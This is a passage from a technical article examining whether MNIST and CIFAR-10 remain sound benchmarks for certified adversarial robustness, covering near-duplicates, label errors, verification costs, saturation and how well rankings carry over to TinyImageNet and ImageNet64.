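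Accuracy falls much less on MNIST, by between 0.08 and 0.41 points for the methods that Yadav and Bottou tabulated. They attribute the fall to repeated use of the test set, but differences in handwriting may explain some of it. Only 48 employees wrote half of the official test digits, and if their writing was a little clearer than average, every method would do better on those digits. Nearest-neighbour classification has almost nothing to tune, yet it loses 0.24 points, about as much as LeNet-5.

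The recovered digits would also help compare certified networks, whose scores differ little. If networks disagreed at the same rate on all 50,000 recovered digits as on the official test images, the smallest statistically significant lead at a perturbation budget of 0.1 would fall from 0.17 percentage points to about 0.08.

### Robust accuracy on new images

The 30 classifiers in Recht's study had no defence against attacks. The largest comparison of robust networks is *OODRobustBench*, in which Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked 706 models on the standard images and on altered or newly collected ones. Their new test sets for CIFAR-10 include Recht's images (called CIFAR-10.1), two other collections of photographs, and CIFAR10-R, which contains drawings and other renditions.

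Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 predicts robust accuracy on Recht's images almost perfectly. A straight line accounts for 99% of the variation between models ($R^2 = 0.99$). Li and colleagues note that RobustBench had earlier found such a line from only 39 models and three kinds of shift. Averaged over all four new sets, the line for ℓ∞ networks is

$$\text{robust accuracy on new images} = 0.64 \times \text{robust accuracy on CIFAR-10} - 6.3$$

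in percentage points. A network with 70% on the standard test set can expect about 38.5% on the new ones, and a ten-point lead shrinks to 6.4. For clean accuracy on Recht's images, leads grew instead. The two slopes are not directly comparable, because the average here includes CIFAR10-R, where robust accuracy falls by 38 points.

Even with an $R^2$ of 0.99, scores on the standard test set are a poor guide to how models with similar scores will rank on new images. The typical distance from the fitted line is still one-tenth of the spread between models, so if scores on the new images had a standard deviation of 8 points, the typical deviation would be 0.8. In Li's results for leading networks, for example, those ranked third to seventh on CIFAR-10 range from 67.8% down to 66.0%. When the test covers both the new sets and 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, all five score between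 42.3% and 42.8%, and the network ranked sixth on CIFAR-10 scores highest among them. The standard test set reliably separates strong networks from weak ones, but a lead of a point or two may not carry over to other images.

### Near-duplicates

CIFAR-10's creators removed duplicates, but their method missed many altered copies. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) trained a network to turn each image into a list of features, found the nearest training image for every test image, and inspected the closest pairs by eye. They found no exact copies, but 286 test images had a near-duplicate in the training set and another 39 had one in the test set, together 3.25% of the test set. They counted as near-duplicates both different versions of the same photograph (recoloured, shifted or rescaled) and pairs so alike that a person would notice the difference only at a second glance.

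Recht and colleagues counted about 800 near-duplicates in the CIFAR-10 test set, or 8% of its images. They inspected the ten nearest neighbours of each image by two measures of similarity. Barz and Denzler's lower count probably misses some, because they looked at only one neighbour per image and stopped after 20 different-looking pairs in a row. MNIST is almost free of exact duplicates. Yadav and Bottou found only three in the whole NIST collection, and MNIST's creators had already removed the one that would have affected their dataset.

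A network can label a near-duplicate correctly by remembering its partner. ResNet-110 made no errors on the duplicated images, compared with 5.3% on the full test set. Suppose a share $d$ of the test images are duplicates and the network succeeds on all of them. Its measured accuracy $A$ then exceeds its accuracy on the other images by

$$\frac{d\,(1 - A)}{1 - d}$$

The lower the score, the more duplicates can inflate it:

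| Measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Largest inflation, 286 duplicates | Largest inflation, 800 duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (clean, ordinary network) | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 73.71% (AutoAttack record, 8/255) | 0.8 points | 2.3 points |
| 40.39% (SortNet, certified, 8/255) | 1.8 points | 5.2 points |

The true inflation for certified networks is probably well below the limit. SortNet misclassifies 45% of unaltered test photographs, so it has probably not memorised its training images. Adversarially trained networks may come closer to the limit, since they fit attacked training images very well if they train for long enough. Barz and Denzler published their list of duplicates, so it is easy to score any network separately on those images.

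They also replaced the duplicates with new images from the parent collection. The average error rate of six architectures rose by 0.41 points, and two networks that had differed by one error swapped ranks. Removing the duplicates explains only part of that rise. ResNet-110 made 51 more errors (0.51 points) after at most 325 images changed, so it must have misclassified at least 16% of the replacements, about three times its error rate on the images that stayed. New images from the parent collection seem to be harder than the originals, as in Recht's study, even when people follow the same instructions to pick them.

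### Extra and synthetic training images

Extra training data can add more copies of test images, especially if it comes from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) describes searching that collection by pixel distance and perceptual similarity and removing about 24,000 duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images, an average of more than two per test image. A looser definition of a duplicate would have marked nearly 14 million.

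*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that removing near-duplicates from its test sets barely changed the clean accuracy of networks trained on very large photo collections. But memorizing duplicates can add little when a network already labels most images correctly. It could raise robust accuracy more, because robust accuracy is usually lower.

Synthetic images leak information about the test set less directly. A generator trained only on CIFAR-10's training set has no access to the test images, but it can produce many variations of the training photographs that have a near-duplicate in the test set. A generator trained on photographs from the web could reproduce test images, since CIFAR-10's photographs came from there. The selection problem also applies to training data, because researchers can leak information without copying any image if they choose generators, or mixtures of real and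 synthetic images, by the resulting classifiers' robust accuracy on the test set.

Li and colleagues' results allow a rough check for leakage. If synthetic images leaked test content, networks trained on them should lose more accuracy than others when the test images change. The best CIFAR-10 network in their comparison, which trained on generated images, averages 44.5% on new and corrupted images, against the 45.4% predicted by the fitted lines. A 2020 network by Rice's team, which trained without generated images, averages 32.1% against a prediction of 33.0%. Both are about a point below prediction, so there is no sign of leakage. The check is weak because half of the average comes from corrupted copies of the original test images, and leaked content would also raise scores on those copies.

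### Wrong labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels in ten test sets. A program flagged 100 MNIST images and 275 CIFAR-10 images whose labels disagreed with a trained network's predictions. Five paid workers then saw each flagged image with its given label and the program's suggestion. The researchers counted the given label as an error if fewer than three workers chose it.

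The workers confirmed 15 errors in MNIST and 54 in CIFAR-10. A majority agreed on the suggested label for only 10 of the errors in MNIST and 18 in CIFAR-10. Most of the rest are ambiguous, and in CIFAR-10 the workers reached no majority on 32 images. The totals are lower bounds, because nobody checked the images the program had not flagged. When experts examined unflagged images in ImageNet, they found problems with 16% of them, though ImageNet has a thousand classes and many are easy to confuse.

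The counts look large beside the leads of the best certified method:

| Number of test images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed label errors | 15 | 54 |
| Errors with an agreed correction | 10 | 18 |
| AD-CERT's lead over the next-best ReLU network, smaller budget | 1 | 48 |
| AD-CERT's lead over the next-best ReLU network, larger budget | 3 | 32 |

A wrong label can change a comparison only if exactly one of the two networks gives that label throughout the ball. Certified networks disagree on about 11% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. If they disagree at the same rate on the 54 mislabelled images, only about six would affect a given comparison, and their effects would partly cancel out. On MNIST at 0.1, many of the 15 mislabelled digits are probably among the 93 on which all six of Mao's networks fail, and those lower every score equally. Label errors therefore matter for MNIST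 leads of one to three images, which are too small to be significant anyway, but hardly affect a lead like SortNet's 455 images.

Northcutt and colleagues likewise found that correcting the labels did not change the ranking of 13 CIFAR-10 classifiers. They also report that smaller networks beat larger ones on the mislabelled images when scored against the corrected labels, perhaps because larger networks learn the labellers' habitual mistakes. The evidence for this on CIFAR-10 is weak because it comes from only 18 images.

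A wrong label can make a correct certificate count as a failure and an incorrect one count as a success. Suppose everyone reads a digit as a 4, but its label is "9". A network that provably answers "4" throughout the ball is right about every image near the original, yet it counts as a failure. If it provably answers "9" instead, it counts as a success, even though the proof guarantees a wrong answer on the unaltered digit and on every nearby image that still looks like a 4. A smaller budget can prevent an attack from making a correct label wrong somewhere in the ball, but it cannot fix a label that is wrong for the unaltered image. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, a network that classified all ten correctable digits as people do could certify at most 99.90% of the test set. A network that had certified the wrong labels would score lower if it learned to classify those digits correctly.

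## Why researchers still use MNIST and CIFAR-10

Researchers still usually report ℓ∞ robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although both test sets contain wrong labels and CIFAR-10's also contains near-copies of training images. There are four arguments for keeping them: it is practical to evaluate on every test image, old results stay comparable with new ones, the task is still unsolved, and a method that fails on small images is unlikely to work on large ones. The last two arguments are much stronger for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST.

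### The cost of testing every image

Computing time matters most for certified accuracy, because verifying a single image can take minutes. De Palma estimated how long verification would take on one GPU and six CPU cores for networks trained with CC-Dist, his method for learning from an adversarially trained teacher. Besides CIFAR-10, he used two larger datasets of 64×64 photographs: TinyImageNet, with 200 classes, and ImageNet64, a downscaled version of ImageNet with all 1,000 classes.

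| Test set and budget | Images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time for all images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10,000 | 81.55% | 64.60% | 30 hours | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10,000 | 55.13% | 35.52% | 3 hours | 1 s |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 10,000 | 43.78% | 27.88% | 3 days | 28 s |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 50,000 | 28.17% | 13.96% | 14 days | 24 s |

Verifying ImageNet64 takes eleven times as long as verifying CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but ImageNet64 has five times as many images. Each image takes only about twice as long, so verifying a random 10,000 would take less than three days.

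De Palma extrapolated these times from the first 500 images of each set, which is risky for ImageNet64. His verifier certified 5.6% of those 500 images but 14% of the full set. The gap is more than five standard errors, so they are unrepresentative, perhaps because the file is sorted by class. His ImageNet64 estimate is probably still roughly right, since he also reports that verification runs on that set took up to about 12 days.

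Low compute requirements help most when researchers want to repeat an experiment. De Palma trained six networks with CC-Dist and six with CC-IBP, the method that CC-Dist extends. He estimates that verifying all twelve takes 29 hours on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 12.5 days at 2/255 and 138 days on ImageNet64. Across the repeated runs at 2/255, certified accuracy averaged 64.43% for CC-Dist and 63.51% for CC-IBP, each with a 95% interval of about ±0.25 points. He repeated the ImageNet64 runs too, but not every research group can spend 138 processor-days on one comparison.

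Even with images as small as CIFAR-10's, networks with only adversarial training are too slow to verify on the full test set, so De Palma tried only the first 500 images for his teacher networks. He certified six images at 2/255 and none at 8/255. Six successes in 500 put certified accuracy at 2/255 below about 2.6%, a much tighter limit than the 31% that follows from ten failures on a similar network.

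New verifiers can be slow as well. Maleki and colleagues tested theirs on 300 MNIST and 200 CIFAR-10 images, at about 43 and 305 seconds per image. At those rates, the full test sets would take about 5 and 35 days. On CIFAR-10, the new verifier certified at most two more images per network than α,β-CROWN, an established verifier, which is too small a difference to show that it would do better on other images. They also timed a verifier based on semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that gives tight bounds but is slow. On an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 units, it took 329 minutes per image, or more than six years for the full test set.

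At the other extreme, Lipschitz networks such as SortNet need only one run per image, so testing them on even a large set of large photographs is practical. Saving computation is therefore a good reason to use small images with branch-and-bound, but a poor one with this kind of network.

### Comparing new results with old ones

Researchers have used the same images and perturbation budgets since 2017 and 2018, so a 2026 paper can compare its certified accuracy at 8/255 with the 21.8% that Wong and colleagues reported in 2018, without rerunning their method. To make such comparisons on a new benchmark, somebody would have to retrain and verify the older methods on it.

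Time limits differ between studies, which can favour teams that allow more time. De Palma allowed his verifier 600 seconds per image, compared with 1,800 in his earlier work and 1,000 in the comparison by Mao and colleagues.

Copying results from earlier papers also introduces mistakes. De Palma's table of earlier results lists a certified accuracy of 53.97% for CROWN-IBP at 2/255 and attributes it to Mao's team. Mao's team got 57.11%, and listed 53.97% beside it as the older published figure. The difference is 314 images, more than most new methods gain, but it does not affect De Palma's conclusions because CC-Dist is far ahead of both figures.

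A more serious problem is that researchers may keep a flawed practice so that their results stay comparable with earlier ones. De Palma writes that he tuned his settings on the evaluation images, as earlier papers had done, which kept the comparison with them fair. A researcher who tuned only on held-out training images would be at a disadvantage against those papers. The practice is not universal, since Maleki and colleagues held out a tenth of the training images for tuning. Changing datasets would not end it, because De Palma also tuned on the evaluation images of TinyImageNet and ImageNet64.

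### How much room is left

On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, the best certified method in the June 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues certifies 9,853 images. An ordinary network classifies 9,950 correctly without any attack, so a new method has about 97 images left to gain. The smallest lead that the test set can detect is typically about 17 images, which leaves room for only five or six detectable improvements. At 0.3 there is no room for meaningful improvement, because the best scores already exceed what a classifier that always agreed with people could reach.

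CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has much more room for improvement. SortNet certifies 4,039 images, and the limit is probably near 9,000 because attacks can change the labels of some images. A lead is typically detectable at 66 images, so there is room for about 75 detectable improvements.

Some researchers have dropped MNIST. De Palma experimented only on CIFAR-10 and the two larger datasets. Melis's team kept MNIST but explained their small gains on it by saying that existing performance was "already saturated".

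MNIST is still useful for comparing how much of a fixed network's robustness different verifiers can prove. Maleki's team compared three verifiers on the MNIST network with one hidden layer, apparently using about 130 images, judging from the percentages. A verifier based on linear programming certified 12% of the images, their new one 52% and the semidefinite one 86%, while the PGD attack failed on 90%. Differences this large are visible even in a small sample, so MNIST can still distinguish verifiers even when it is saturated for training methods.

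A benchmark with room for improvement may still not distinguish between methods. At 8/255, the best newer method in the comparison by Mao's team led IBP by only 13 images. De Palma's teacher did not help there either. The average was 35.05% with it and 34.89% without it, and the intervals overlap almost completely. He suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this budget. If so, a new training method for them could be an advance and still show no gain in certified accuracy at 8/255.

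### Whether rankings carry over to larger images

The claim that results on small images predict results on large ones is the most important of the four, because few people need a classifier for 32×32 photographs. Mao and colleagues tested six certified training methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet with the same code, so their results show whether the same methods perform best on each dataset.

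Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For $n$ methods without ties, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the number of places a method moves between the two rankings. From CIFAR-10 at 2/255 to TinyImageNet at 1/255, CROWN-IBP rises two places, SABR falls two and the other four methods stay where they were. The sum of squares is 8, so $\rho = 1 - 48/210 \approx 0.77$.

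The table gives the correlation between certified accuracy on each small benchmark and on TinyImageNet. The last column uses the three-run averages for the small benchmarks but still a single run for TinyImageNet.

| Benchmark | One run | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | −0.03 | 0.37 |

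Only CIFAR-10 at 2/255 seems to predict the order of methods on TinyImageNet, and six methods are weak evidence even for that. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of 0.77 or stronger, positive or negative, would occur about one time in ten. The low correlations on the other benchmarks are no more reliable, because most of the scores there are close together. Averaging three runs was enough to move the correlation at 8/255 from about zero to 0.37.

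Adding SortNet, CC-Dist and AD-CERT from the comparison by Melis's team makes nine methods. Across these, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet results is 0.92 when CIFAR-10 is tested at 2/255 and 0.10 when it is tested at 8/255. The three methods that certify the most CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 are also the best three on TinyImageNet, while SortNet, which is first at 8/255, is last on TinyImageNet. This is better evidence, but the top three methods all combine interval bounds with an attack, so they hardly count as three independent cases.

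The poor prediction from CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 may be due more to the budget than to the images. Even within CIFAR-10, the rankings of Mao's six methods at 2/255 and 8/255 have a correlation of only 0.43. In tests on photographs of faces, doubling an image's width helped an attacker as much as doubling the budget. If the same is true here, 1/255 on TinyImageNet is about as severe as 2/255 on CIFAR-10, which would explain why CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 are the better guide to TinyImageNet.

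### Whether improvements carry over

Researchers usually want to know if an improvement will survive on larger images, and De Palma's experiments test this more directly than a ranking does. He added a teacher to four existing methods and averaged several runs with and without it. One of the four, IBP-R, is adversarial training with a penalty on loose bounds. The table gives the change in certified accuracy, in percentage points:

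| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | +0.92 | +0.16 | +1.16 |
| SABR | +0.79 | −0.05 | +0.85 |
| MTL-IBP | +0.88 | −0.11 | +0.89 |
| IBP-R | +0.90 | – | +1.07 |

The gains at 2/255 are almost the same size on TinyImageNet, and CC-IBP also gains 0.56 points on ImageNet64. The 95% intervals with and without the teacher overlap for SABR and IBP-R, but the gains for CC-IBP and MTL-IBP are clear on both datasets. Someone who tested only at 8/255 would have concluded that the teacher does not improve certified accuracy.

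De Palma also used early CIFAR-10 experiments to choose how strongly the student should imitate the teacher, then kept that value for every dataset. Small benchmarks should be used this way, to settle choices with quick experiments before the slower ones begin. The weight on interval bounds did not carry over, and he used smaller values on the larger datasets than on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

### When small images mislead

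Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, provide a case in which CIFAR-10 gives the wrong answer. They built Lipschitz networks for ℓ2 budgets and enlarged them to as many as two billion parameters. The table gives the certified accuracy of two sizes at three ℓ2 budgets:

| Test set | Parameters | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
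| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 64 million | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 256 million | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

The larger network does worse than the smaller one on CIFAR-10 at the two larger perturbation budgets, but better on TinyImageNet at all three. A researcher with only the CIFAR-10 results might have given up on larger networks. On ImageNet, however, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose again, from 40.3% to 41.2%, when the network grew from one billion parameters to two billion.

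Hu and colleagues attribute the decline on CIFAR-10 to overfitting on its small training set of 50,000 images. Their results support this, since a network with 512 million parameters beats one with 256 million at every budget when synthetic training images are used. The obstacle was therefore the number of training images, not the size of the photographs. Methods that need a lot of data are the most likely to fail on CIFAR-10 and succeed elsewhere, unless researchers add training images.

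The same paper also reports results for five networks on both CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet at the same budgets. The networks rank in the same order on both test sets at 36/255, but the correlation drops to 0.10 at 108/255, so mismatched budgets cannot be the only reason rankings fail to carry over. The comparison is less exact because one of the five designs has 236 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 billion on TinyImageNet.

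These networks' ImageNet certificates guarantee little ℓ∞ robustness. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to $(36/255)/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.09/255, less than a tenth of a brightness level. The largest network's lead is also smaller than the three points that Hu's team claim, because an earlier network with 86 million parameters had reached 40.7%, half a point behind, with the help of synthetic images.

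### Larger test sets as alternatives

TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 are the obvious alternatives to MNIST and CIFAR-10 for measuring certified ℓ∞ robustness, but accuracy on them is low even when the images are unaltered. A network trained with CC-Dist misclassifies 56% of unaltered TinyImageNet images and 72% of ImageNet64 images. Even with ordinary training, the same type of network gets only 48% of TinyImageNet right. A new method can therefore raise certified accuracy by recognising more objects, without making the network more robust on images it already recognised.

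Their usual perturbation budget is also only 1/255, so neither collection replaces CIFAR-10 as a test of larger perturbations. ImageNet64 does have the advantage of a larger test set, with 50,000 images. At a certified accuracy near 14%, its sampling margin is about ±0.3 points, compared with ±0.9 for the best certified results on CIFAR-10.

Given these costs and weaknesses, TinyImageNet makes more sense as a second test than as a replacement for CIFAR-10. A team can develop a method on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and then check the finished method on TinyImageNet, which adds about three days of verification per network. If the method is meant to benefit from more data or larger networks, the team should run this check before abandoning it, because CIFAR-10 results are most likely to be misleading for methods of that kind.
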